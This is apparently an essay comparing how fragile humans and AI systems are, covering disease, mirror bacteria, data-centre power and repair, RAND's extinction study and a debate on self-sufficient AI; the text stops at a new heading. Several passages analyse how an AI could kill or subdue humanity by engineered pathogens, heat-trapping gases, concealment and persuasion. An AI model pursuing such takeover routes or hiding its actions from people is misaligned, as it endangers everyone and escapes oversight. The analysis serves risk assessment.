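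The difference between a chip and a working data centre is clearest when cooling fails. Suppose a rack of servers drawing 40 kilowatts shares 20 cubic metres of air and keeps running after the cooling stops. Warming a cubic metre of air by 1°C takes about 1.2 kilojoules, so the air would warm by about 1.7°C a second and be 25°C hotter after 15 seconds. In a real room, the metal and walls absorb some of the heat, so the rise takes minutes. A person who stops losing heat would take hours to overheat, because the body produces little heat for its weight.

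Overheating seldom destroys computer chips, because they switch themselves off. The service stops, but it can resume once someone restores the cooling. A person has no safe way to switch off, and a core temperature of 42°C is usually fatal.

The table gathers the main figures. Those for chips assume that the power supply, coolant and surrounding parts still work.

| Hazard | Human body | Chip | Working data centre |
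|---|---|---|---|
| Humid heat | Core temperature starts to climb at about 31°C wet-bulb in Vecellio and colleagues; theoretical limit of 35°C in Sherwood and Huber | Slows down at a chip temperature of about 80–95°C | Recommended supply air 18–27°C; many servers accept 35°C |
| Dry heat | Core temperature starts to climb at 25.8–27.8°C wet-bulb, or air at about 50°C in the driest trials | As above | As above |
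| Cold | Hypothermia below a core temperature of 35°C | Commercial parts guaranteed to about 0°C, industrial parts to −40°C | Frozen pipes and condensation after a power cut |
| Vacuum | Unconscious in 10–15 seconds | Works if something removes the heat | Air cooling fails; needs radiators |
| Accumulated radiation | About 4.5 Gy kills half within 60 days, according to PNNL | Memory irregularities from 20 Gy; no permanent failure up to 150 Gy in Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | Depends on the weakest part |
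| Errors from protons | No direct equivalent | One silent error per 0.17 Gy | Host server crashes about once per 4–4.5 Gy from either processor or memory |
| Total loss of cooling | About 3.5 hours from 37°C to 42°C at rest | Slows down or switches off within seconds to minutes | Shuts down within minutes |
| Seawater | Hours of swimming if the water is warm | Short-circuits if powered and exposed | Same, unless sealed |

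### Self-repair

The human body also repairs itself, which takes food and rest but often no doctor. Blood clots within minutes, skin closes over a cut in days, and a broken arm usually heals in a couple of months. The body replaces the lining of the gut every few days and red blood cells about every four months. Cells repair most breaks in their own DNA.

Because the body can repair itself, the harm from radiation depends partly on how quickly the dose arrives. The 7.5 Gy that a Suncatcher chip would absorb in five years is more than enough to kill most untreated people if they receive it all at once, partly because a large sudden dose destroys the marrow cells needed to replace the ones lost. If the dose were spread over five years, the marrow would have time to replace many of the lost cells, but the radiation would still raise the risk of cancer and might make people ill.

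The human body cannot regrow a leg or most damaged brain tissue, and it repairs itself less well with age. Still, many people live for 80 years with only occasional medical help. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues plan for the chips in their satellites to last five years.

Chips have only a few substitutes for healing. Some of the charge that radiation traps in them leaks away over time, memory chips have spare rows of cells to replace faulty ones, and software can move work from a dead chip to a live one. None of this mends a burnt-out transistor or a corroded contact. In Google's data centres, technicians replace failed chips by hand, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call simple and cheap on Earth but impracticable in space. They think the simplest solution in space is to launch spare chips with the working ones. Once the spares are used up, somebody has to make and deliver more.

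## Human dependence on the living world and exposure to disease

The human body needs food to repair itself, and nearly everything people eat comes from other living things. A person needs roughly 2,100 kilocalories a day. The world stores about 900 million tonnes of grain, which provides about 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram. If every harvest failed, these stores would feed eight billion people for about six months, assuming the grain was shared perfectly and none went to livestock. A digital agent doesn't eat, so famine would affect it only by harming the people who maintain it.

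People also breathe oxygen that plants and algae made, but the air holds so much of it that if photosynthesis stopped, everyone would starve long before anyone had trouble breathing. Even if all the world's plants, animals and soil matter then rotted or burned, the amount of oxygen in the air would fall by less than 1%.

Humans need a tolerable climate largely because crops do. In a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could dim the sun for years and ruin harvests far from the fighting. The review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that more than five billion people could die after such a war between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues predict less soot and milder effects.

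Slower damage to ecosystems looks less dangerous to the human species. In his review of what societies draw from nature, the economist Partha Dasgupta expects nature's decline to do great harm, but as ÓhÉigeartaigh notes, he doesn't describe a direct route to extinction. Kareiva and Carranza surveyed the literature in 2018 and thought civilisation would survive unless something as unlikely as losing 90% of biodiversity happened. The philosopher Toby Ord is less comfortable, and treats environmental damage as a source of threats nobody has yet identified.

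These judgements concern damage people do by accident while farming, building and burning fuel. A deliberate attack could do more harm for its size, because rice, wheat and maize supply roughly half the calories people eat, and a disease of one crop can affect fields on several continents. Even so, a famine that kills billions is much easier to imagine than one that kills everybody, since fishing, herding and gardening would continue somewhere.

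### Why disease is the sharpest difference

Disease is a sharper difference between people and digital agents than hunger is, because it spreads by itself and harms living things but not machines. Someone who releases a contagious disease has to reach only the first few victims.

Suppose each infected person infects three others. After 21 rounds of infection, the latest round alone would come to more than ten billion cases, which is more people than there are. With a week between rounds, that would take about five months. Real epidemics slow down before then, because an infected person meets fewer and fewer people who can still catch the disease. In the standard simple model, the share of the population that eventually catches it, z, satisfies

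z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

where R is the number of people each case infects at the start. If R is 3, z is about 0.94. Some 480 million people would never catch the disease, even if nobody took any precautions and everybody mixed freely with everybody else.

A very deadly disease may also stop spreading sooner, because it kills its hosts before they pass it on or frightens everyone else into staying at home. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), told the podcast 80,000 Hours that this tendency fails when a disease takes a long time to kill. HIV typically takes eight to ten years to cause fatal illness, and by then its victims may have infected many others. The tendency also fails when the pathogen can live outside its victims. Fungal infections have wiped out several species of frog, since the fungus can survive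 in a pond after the frogs there have died.

Evolution gives people some protection from pathogens, because natural selection favours whatever reproduces, and killing the host often doesn't help a pathogen do that. According to Snyder-Beattie, Soviet weapons scientists who grew deadly bacteria in huge vats found that the bacteria became better at living in vats and worse at killing.

The historical record is mildly reassuring about natural disease. Disease contributed to 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of humanity. Koch and colleagues estimate that diseases carried by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas. This is the worst case on record for a large human population, and some people still survived. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main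 cause of human extinction, though a pandemic might contribute to it.

Designed pathogens lack such a record. States have mostly had good reason to avoid the worst ones, because a plague might spread back and kill the people who released it. That risk deters an AI only as far as it needs human workers or cares about human lives. Malicious software is the nearest digital equivalent of a plague, but an operator can wipe an infected machine and reload a clean copy.

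### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet, are the biological hazard that has most worried researchers since 2024. Many molecules in living things are chiral, which means they can take two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. It could only come from a laboratory, because evolution proceeds in small steps and would have to reverse all these molecules together to turn ordinary life into mirror life.

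Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, describes a 2019 workshop in Virginia where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for bold projects and chose creating a mirror organism as a leading candidate. John Glass, who was there, recalls that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended. Five years later Glass was one of 38 scientists who signed a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that most of them had at first been sceptical of the risks, and that they now thought nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they were safe.

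Bacteria constantly enter the body through small injuries to the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them away. Its first line of defence relies on receptors that fit particular molecules on the surface of microbes. The *Microbial Primer* on mirror bacteria states that virtually all the molecules these receptors are known to recognise are chiral, meaning that they differ from their mirror images. The mirror forms would therefore probably not fit the receptors, and the body might not start an immune response. White blood cells would also struggle to find, swallow and digest the bacteria, because each of those steps depends on molecules that fit together.

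Antibodies are more flexible and can bind to almost any shape. But to produce most kinds in quantity, the body first has to cut an invader's proteins into fragments and display them to other immune cells. Its enzymes have trouble cutting mirror proteins. The immunologist Timothy Hand told Ornes that he was unworried at first because antibodies are so adaptable, but changed his mind after looking at the steps that lead to their production.

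A mirror bacterium could not feed on most of the body's sugars and proteins, but blood contains some small nutrients that have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think these would be enough for it to grow. The infection might then kill through the number of bacteria alone, without the traits that ordinary pathogens have evolved for attacking people. Snyder-Beattie compares the result to life without an immune system. Children born with defects in certain immune receptors usually die young.

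Several scientists think this picture is too bleak. *Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes* points to the alternative complement pathway, a part of the immune system that is always active and attacks anything without the body's own protective markers. Natural pathogens evade it with enzymes and blocking molecules of the normal handedness, which a mirror bacterium would lack. The *Microbial Primer* agrees that some complement activity and some antimicrobial molecules might still work, but doubts that the body would make enough of them without a signal of infection. One of the main disputes is therefore whether an always-active defence can clear an infection without a wider immune response.

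Some direct evidence indicates that bodies can recognise mirror molecules. A few natural bacteria coat themselves in right-handed amino acids. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* describes a vaccine made from one such coating, which produced antibodies and helped immune cells engulf the bacteria. It concludes that mammals would have some defence, but would rely on a weaker kind of response. Zhu (2025), whose laboratory makes mirror-image proteins and DNA, adds that bacteria carry complex sugars whose handedness already varies in nature. A whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger reaction than its proteins do alone.

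Existing antibiotics would probably do little against mirror bacteria. *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections* tested this indirectly by using mirror versions of four approved antibiotics on ordinary bacteria, which should respond to them as mirror bacteria would to the ordinary drugs. The mirror antibiotics had little or no effect.

Mirror bacteria would be worse than a disease that infects only people, because animals and plants share our molecular handedness and their immune systems seem to have similar limitations. Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. Infected crops and wildlife could repeatedly expose people to the bacteria, and crop losses could cause hunger. An orchard disease may take more than a year to cross an orchard, as Snyder-Beattie points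 out, but insects, birds and travellers could spread mirror bacteria much faster.

It is uncertain how well mirror bacteria would survive outside a host. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them. But most of the food in soil and water has the wrong handedness for them. In *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues (2026) modelled mirror life in closed and open ecosystems with rival microbes, predators and scarce nutrients. They found that poor food and established competitors limited its growth and persistence under a broad range of conditions.

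That result weakens the scenario in which mirror bacteria overrun the world's soils. It does less to weaken the one Snyder-Beattie described to 80,000 Hours, in which they never become common but exist in traces nearly everywhere. Even bacteria that compete poorly could be dangerous if infected animals kept returning them to the soil and each infection were hard to survive. The danger would be removed only if ecological constraints stopped the bacteria from persisting at all, or if immune defences worked better than Adamala and colleagues expect. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic above 10% but below 80%.

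There should be time to find out. Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to make mirror life was at least a decade away, and two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that it could come within 10 to 30 years. Zhu considers it far beyond present science and notes that his group took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment. AI could shorten all these timelines. The UN's scientific advisory board, quoted by BBC Science Focus, concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. But signatories of the warning believe nobody is now trying to build a mirror bacterium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, and UNESCO has recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells.

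### Estimates and sceptics

Snyder-Beattie thinks there is a 1% to 3% chance of a biological catastrophe that would threaten human survival within our lifetimes. This is his own judgement, and he gave 80,000 Hours no calculation. He said this made him more likely to die in such a catastrophe than in a car accident. An American's lifetime risk of dying on the road is about 1%, so the comparison is reasonable if the catastrophe kills most people. He previously estimated the risk of extinction from mirror bacteria alone at 1% to 2%, and thinks the scientists' warning may have cut it to about 0.25%.

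Other estimates vary widely. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered disease at about 1 in 30 over the coming century. In a 2017 paper, Snyder-Beattie and Piers Millett called the likelihood of extinction from a biological weapon "extremely low", though not zero. Some of the difference arises because a catastrophe can threaten survival without ending it, but nobody has enough data to settle the rest.

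The sceptics' best evidence is how hard biological weapons have been to make and use. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had about $3 million a year for chemical and biological weapons and wanted to kill nearly everyone outside the cult. Its chemical attacks killed people, but its biological attacks failed. Laboratory work requires practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions, and an attacker also needs physical materials, which suppliers can refuse to sell. An attacker also can't rehearse a global pandemic to check that the weapon works. The biotechnologist Andy Ellington told Ornes that mirror life, in particular, was "about position 382 on my list" of dangers to humanity.

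These practical obstacles would most hinder a small group of amateurs with a chatbot. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Snyder-Beattie, raised the possibility that openly published models could one day let dozens of people do what once took thousands of Soviet scientists, and nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. An AI acting for itself could also hire skilled people who didn't know what they were working on. Many scientists in the Soviet programme thought they were studying how to prevent disease. The obstacles may delay an attack considerably, but they hindered human groups with little money or expertise, so they are weaker evidence about an AI that could obtain both.

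### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Michael Vermeer described the project for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team tried to disprove their starting hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they excluded catastrophes that left survivors.

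They examined nuclear war first and found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with it. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, they would not be enough to hit everyone or irradiate all the farmland. The fires would also put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did.

Their second scenario was engineered disease. Vermeer thinks somebody could probably design pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. But some communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would have to find and kill them in some other way. According to the report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

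The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole Earth too hot for people. The team called this a true extinction threat that might refute its hypothesis, although it was unclear what AI would contribute. The quantity needed is less than the world's annual output of plastic, but producing it would still take an enormous industry, which governments could see operating long before the planet became uninhabitable.

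The team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to succeed:

- an objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

They thought the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. Some of these requirements seem firmer than others. An AI with its own robots and factories would have less need to persuade anybody. An AI might also cause extinction unintentionally. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes the worry that a very capable system could change the Earth's environment on a large scale because it was indifferent to human survival. RAND found that none of its three scenarios could happen by accident, but this was partly because each required secrecy, which an AI that already ruled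 the planet would not need. The need to operate without people is much harder to avoid, at least for an AI that has goals to pursue after humans are gone.

Vermeer illustrates how hard it would be to kill everyone. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks even a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The table assumes a population of exactly eight billion and a disease that infects everyone.

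| Share of infected people who die | Survivors worldwide | Survivors in a city of ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 million | 100,000 |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | 1,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | 10 |

The assumption that everyone catches the disease is pessimistic. If 6% escaped infection, as in the simple model with R = 3, 480 million people would survive, 600 times as many as if everyone were infected. But the calculation also leaves out what would happen to the survivors afterward. At 99.99% lethality, a town of 50,000 would have about five survivors, with no power, no medicine and no reason to expect help. RAND acknowledges that so few survivors would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, and that several kinds of attack together might succeed even if each would fail alone.

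The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND gave no reason why a very advanced AI should limit itself to three methods people have already thought of. The objection is logically correct, since examining three scenarios can't show that no fourth exists. But it doesn't establish how likely a fourth is, and a reader of the reply complained that it offered no concrete example. RAND's evidence is best taken as showing that the familiar methods are harder to carry out than they seem.

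The Observatory's other main objection is that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in May 1940, roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI could take control in a similar way, then cause extinction slowly by any means. But the conquest took more force than the bombing alone, because the German army had already overrun much of the country. The Dutch government also escaped to London and continued the war from there, and an AI would have to leave no such refuge.

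The general point still holds after these corrections. A ruler with centuries available could kill isolated villagers much more easily than an attacker in a collapsing society could. But in that case people lose their influence over the future when they lose control, and their physical fragility matters mainly because the AI exploited it to take control. RAND answered a narrower question, whether an AI could destroy the species directly, and the Observatory's objection does not refute most of that answer.

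### What protects the species

To cause human extinction, a catastrophe has to kill people in almost every environment on Earth and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. People live in deserts, on remote islands and inside the Arctic Circle, and they eat different foods. They can also study a threat and respond to it, with measures as simple as masks and air filters.

Genetic variety gives humans some protection against disease. About 1% of people of northern European descent carry two copies of a gene variant that makes them highly resistant to most strains of HIV, even though the variant arose before HIV infected humans. Digital agents that run from identical weights have no such variation. However, genetic variety would help much less against mirror bacteria, which would be made of mirror-image molecules, because every human immune system is built from molecules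 of the same handedness.

Isolation has protected people from epidemics before. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine, and no one there died of influenza. Nearby Western Samoa let in a ship with sick passengers, and about a fifth of its people died. Isolation can also leave people vulnerable, as it did in the Americas after 1492, because those who have long avoided a disease may have little immunity when it arrives. It also works only while some places remain free of the disease. People on an island can wait for a human epidemic to end elsewhere, but a bacterium that lives in soil and seabirds might never disappear.

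An intelligent enemy could search for the people who hid. The search would take a long time and a lot of resources, because it would have to cover forests, mountains, ships and bunkers. The AI would need to keep its drones flying and its data centres running throughout, when most of the people who used to supply the electricity and spare parts would be dead.

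## Digital agents' dependence on power, chips and repair

If everyone who works on power grids and in data centres disappeared, most of the world's digital agents would stop within days. Their weights would remain on disks and most of their chips would still work, but nobody would restore the power when it failed. The things an agent needs would last anywhere from seconds to years.

### Cooling and backup power

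When the mains power fails, batteries keep the servers running until diesel generators start, which can take up to a minute. Most data centres don't connect their cooling systems to those batteries, so the pumps and fans stop while the chips keep producing heat. In an air-cooled hall, the temperature rises during that minute but usually not enough to interrupt the servers. Many of the newest AI chips give off too much heat for air cooling, so operators cool them with liquid, often pumped through a metal "cold plate" fixed to each chip. *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Davis and Bizo, 2023) estimates that chips with ordinary cold plates have only seconds before they overheat once the pumps lose power. Servers submerged in a tank of non-conducting liquid have minutes, because there is much more liquid to warm up.

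Engineers can delay overheating in a power cut by connecting the cooling pumps to batteries and storing cold water. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) modelled a complete loss of mains power. With neither precaution, temperatures passed the recommended limits within seconds. Battery-backed pumps delayed the rise, and a large enough tank of chilled water kept the servers within their limits. In a live test, the measured water temperatures were within 0.2°C of the model's. Wild also warns that the water may get so warm during an outage that the chillers shut down again a few minutes after they restart.

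Automatic controls can handle all of this, but they can't deliver diesel. Microsoft's *Datacenter fuel safety and sustainability fact sheet* (2022) reports that its sites store up to 48 hours of fuel, and Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* gives an industry maximum of 96 hours. The trade magazine Mission Critical reports that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) estimates that most generators would last no more than a day or two with nobody to refill the tanks and check the oil.

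A data centre the size of Amazon's in New Carlisle, with a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, would need about 6.6 million litres of diesel a day, or some 200 tanker loads, to run at full load on generators. It would use about 26 million kilowatt-hours a day, and a large diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour. Hospitals and other data centres would need diesel at the same time. Lawrence (2026), in *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise*, reports that fuel suppliers were overwhelmed during the Spanish blackout of 2025 and Airbus's data centre in Madrid ran critically short. That blackout lasted less than a day in most places. Lawrence expects some of the largest new sites to have their own power stations. These would make them less dependent on the grid, but a gas-fired station still needs a working pipeline.

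### The grid

Nobody has tested how long a national grid would run without people, and the most detailed estimate is informal. In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, from the newspaper column The Straight Dope, a power-plant engineer who writes as Una guesses that scattered blackouts would begin four to six hours after the staff vanished. Una expects most of the United States and Canada to lose power within 24 hours, and only a few isolated sites to have any after a week.

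| Type of plant | If nobody is there | If operators stay but fuel deliveries stop |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Many shut down within 12–18 hours | 45–60 days, or six months or more at reduced output |
| Gas | Pipelines keep their pressure for 1–3 days | Most plants store little or no gas |
| Nuclear | Perhaps a few days to a week | A year or more |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential part wears out |

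Coal plants fail early without staff because they need constant attention. Bulldozers have to push coal onto the conveyors, and in Una's experience an operator has to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours. The rest of the grid can then fail much faster than the individual plants would. In August 2003, a fairly small fault in North America spread and shut down more than 265 power plants within a few hours, even though their operators were at work. Those operators isolated a large working area in western New York, which would probably have lost power without them, and later used it to restart the rest.

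Una's figures date from the early 2000s, when coal supplied about half of American electricity. Coal now supplies about a sixth, and wind and solar power have grown. But most wind and solar plants disconnect when the grid around them fails, so the newer mix probably wouldn't keep a whole country supplied for much longer than the old one.

Much of a control-room operator's work is reading instruments, answering alarms and switching lines, which an AI could do without a robot. If AI already ran the control rooms and people only moved fuel and repaired equipment, nuclear and hydroelectric plants might run for months after those people died. Automating control rooms could therefore give a digital population more time to find other workers, long before robots could do everything.

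A long blackout would also endanger people. When southern California lost power in 2011, San Diego's sewage pumps backed up in less than 12 hours, according to National Geographic. Tap water also fails once the pumps that supply it stop. Many people would die in a blackout that never ended, but people can still act without electricity, for example by carrying water from a river, while an agent cannot run in a data centre without power.

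### Repairs and spare parts

Even with steady power, hardware in a large AI cluster fails often. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe training runs at Meta. A run on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, 78% of them due to hardware. With 100,000 chips, a failure occurred every 18 minutes. Conventional training needs every chip to work at once, so each failure stopped the whole cluster for about ten minutes, and only 44% of the cluster's time went to useful work. The team raised this to 80% by dividing the chips into groups, so the others could continue while one restarted.

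Most of these interruptions don't destroy a chip. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on a Korean cluster of 504 chips. Ten produced an error code from the chip, and the prescribed remedy for each was to restart a program, reset the chip or reboot the server, all of which software can do. The median downtime was 1.9 hours when software retried the job and 3.3 hours when people restarted it.

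Other faults need more investigation. Automatic retries rescued only four of 12 interrupted jobs on the Korean cluster. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven machines, and engineers took several hours to several days to find the causes. An AI could probably learn to diagnose these faults, but a person or robot would still have to physically remove the faulty machine.

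Estimates of how often AI chips fail permanently vary widely. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) cites David Bader, a professor of data science, who says that about 9% fail each year. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 25 a day, and a copy of Kimi K3 running on 16 chips, as in Lambda's test, would lose one about every eight months. If nobody replaced the failed chips, about half of a large stock would remain after seven years and 15% after 20.

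*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM found a higher rate of hardware failure in its AI clusters, 2% to 5% a month, and that many of these failures needed repair by the vendor. Without any repairs, half the equipment would be out of use in one to three years. The software engineer Sean Goedecke gives an example of a lower failure rate, a university cluster whose owner claimed that less than 20% of it had failed in six years. At that rate, half would still work after almost 19 years. He also notes that Google has reported using eight-year-old AI chips at full load.

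Companies often replace chips before they break. Fortune (2026) reports that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years because newer chips do far more computing with the same electricity. A digital population that couldn't get new chips would have no reason to throw the old ones away. It could also run them more slowly and keep them cooler, which should make them last longer.

Like chips, large transformers need replacing. They change the voltage between power stations, transmission lines and users, and new ones take years to obtain. Power Magazine cites average waits in mid-2025 of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid. By May 2026, pv magazine (2026) reported waits of up to four years for the largest. These delays are partly due to full order books, so an AI with enough money might be able to pay for earlier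 delivery, but not if the people who build transformers were dead.

### New chips

A digital population that cannot make new chips will eventually die out, however well it maintains its old ones. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which supplies NVIDIA, is the largest contract chipmaker, meaning a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. It had 72.5% of contract chip-making sales between April and June, and Samsung came second with 5.9% (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026).

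Those sales include cheap chips for cars and televisions. Production of advanced chips is even more concentrated. *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips above 90%. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* estimates that factories in Taiwan itself make about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, which do calculations. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of its term. Taiwan has said that shifting 40% of its capacity is impossible.

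A war, blockade or earthquake in Taiwan could therefore cut off most of the world's supply of new AI chips. Existing chips would keep running, so the loss would take years to shrink the digital population much. People don't depend this heavily on any one island for their food. TSMC also relies on a few specialised suppliers, including the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. Rebuilding such an industry would take years, even for people who had the designs.

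### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a test for when AI no longer needs people. Under her test, a population of AIs is self-sufficient if the AIs could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if every human suddenly died. The population includes its chips, power stations, factories and robots as well as its software.

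To survive, the AIs would need robots to repair the power supply and the buildings. They could make more copies of themselves on existing hardware by making their software more efficient, but only up to a limit. After that, they would have to mine quartz, refine it into silicon, make chips and build more data centres and power plants. Cotra adds that they would need to find substitutes when materials ran short and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

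The test depends on what people have built, not only on what AI could do in principle. A model might be able to run a power station with robots, but it would fail the test if people still did the work and too few robots existed to replace them. Cotra considers this a strength of the definition, because she expects companies to automate AI production as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

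She thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. There may be a period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the industry and nobody knows whether the AIs could manage without them.

### Cotra and Lee's debate

In 2026, the magazine Asterisk published *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10% to 20% chance that it would never arrive.

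Lee's main reason is that machines spread through the physical world more slowly than people expect. Six years earlier, he saw small delivery robots from the company Starship bringing lunch to people at a university. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. He suspects the cost of repairs and human help left too little profit. Driverless taxis have also spread slowly. Waymo's software handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the remaining cases would take.

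These cases show how long a business can take to expand when customers, margins and regulators limit it. They are weaker evidence about AI companies with huge budgets and a shortage of chips, and weaker still about an AI that already controlled factories and didn't need to make a profit.

Cotra and Lee disagreed about whether humanoid robots mainly lack good bodies or good control software. Cotra pointed out that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, and she thinks their limited intelligence is the main obstacle. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful without changing their bodies. Lee thinks the bodies also aren't good enough. A human hand is full of touch sensors and moves very precisely, so it can pick up something fragile without crushing it. That is harder for a robot than dancing.

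Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, summarised an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that robots lack the sensors to record what a human hand feels, so they can't learn from that information. The usual reply is that a robot could combine other sensors, as driverless cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes. Lee conceded that clumsy hands might not matter much if robots were cheap and reliable, since people could redesign machines "to have bigger knobs or something".

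Lee expects the move from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots to take 10 to 20 years. Cotra asked whether Lee would trust the trend if production of good robots were doubling every year. At that pace, factories that made 10,000 robots in the first year would have made about 10 million in total after ten years and 100 million after a little more than 13. Ten million might be enough for Cotra's forecast, since she thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size needs millions of bodies. Lee replied that the trend has to start with robots worth building, and that production figures alone can mislead if the robots soon break.

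In a steady state, the number of working robots equals the number made each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts. Factories making 10 million robots a year could maintain a workforce of 100 million if each robot lasted ten years, but only about 190,000 if each lasted a week. Lee contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days. Repair by other robots would help, but it would take some of their time and require spare parts.

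Lee also thinks human bodies may have advantages that steel and plastic can't match. A cut finger heals, and we don't know how to manufacture anything similar. He compares this to flight, where engineers can build an airliner but not a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Cotra agrees that biology might offer a better technology, but worries that very intelligent AI might skip ordinary robots and direct people in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Nobody has built such machines, and Lee and Cotra disagree about how quickly a superhuman AI could.

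Knowledge is another obstacle, especially in chip plants. Lee imagines that every semiconductor worker disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on those skills while the experts are still there, because chips are scarce and profitable. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently capable AI could work from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

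Lee was less sure about the incentive to automate chip plants. He suspects that they have already automated most routine tasks, and that the remaining workers matter because they can fix unusual faults. Replacing those workers would save their wages but might not produce many more chips. Collier and Cotra answered that trained people are scarce, which makes new plants hard to build, so automation could raise output by making it easier to build them. This seems a good reason to expect more automation inside chip plants, but a weaker reason to expect it in the mines, chemical works and repair crews they depend on, where Cotra is relying on robots that can do almost any job.

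They were closer on how many people AI needs today. Cotra guessed tens of millions, and Lee agreed. Cotra suggested that this might fall to thousands of people working with millions of robots. These people might wear cameras and earpieces so that AI could tell them what to do. Lee accepted that AI could direct a society of willing workers like this a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he thought the number would stay far above thousands because the jobs are so scattered. For example, somebody has to be at the mine in Chile to do the 1% of the work that the robot there can't, and somebody else has to crawl under a floor to connect a cable.

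Lee and Cotra would both change their forecasts if robots improved faster or slower than they expect. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their cost and how easily they can be repaired. He expects factories to prefer specialised machines with a human helper, so rapid growth in humanoids would suggest he was wrong. Cotra would also count how many tasks in mining, power and chip-making people still do. No such count exists, so her guess of tens of millions could be wrong by a large factor. Lee's doubts about robot hands are based on the models on sale when he spoke, and better ones could soon prove him wrong. His arguments about lifespan and numbers should hold for longer, because people would have to build and run the machines to disprove them.

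### Whether killing everyone would be self-defeating

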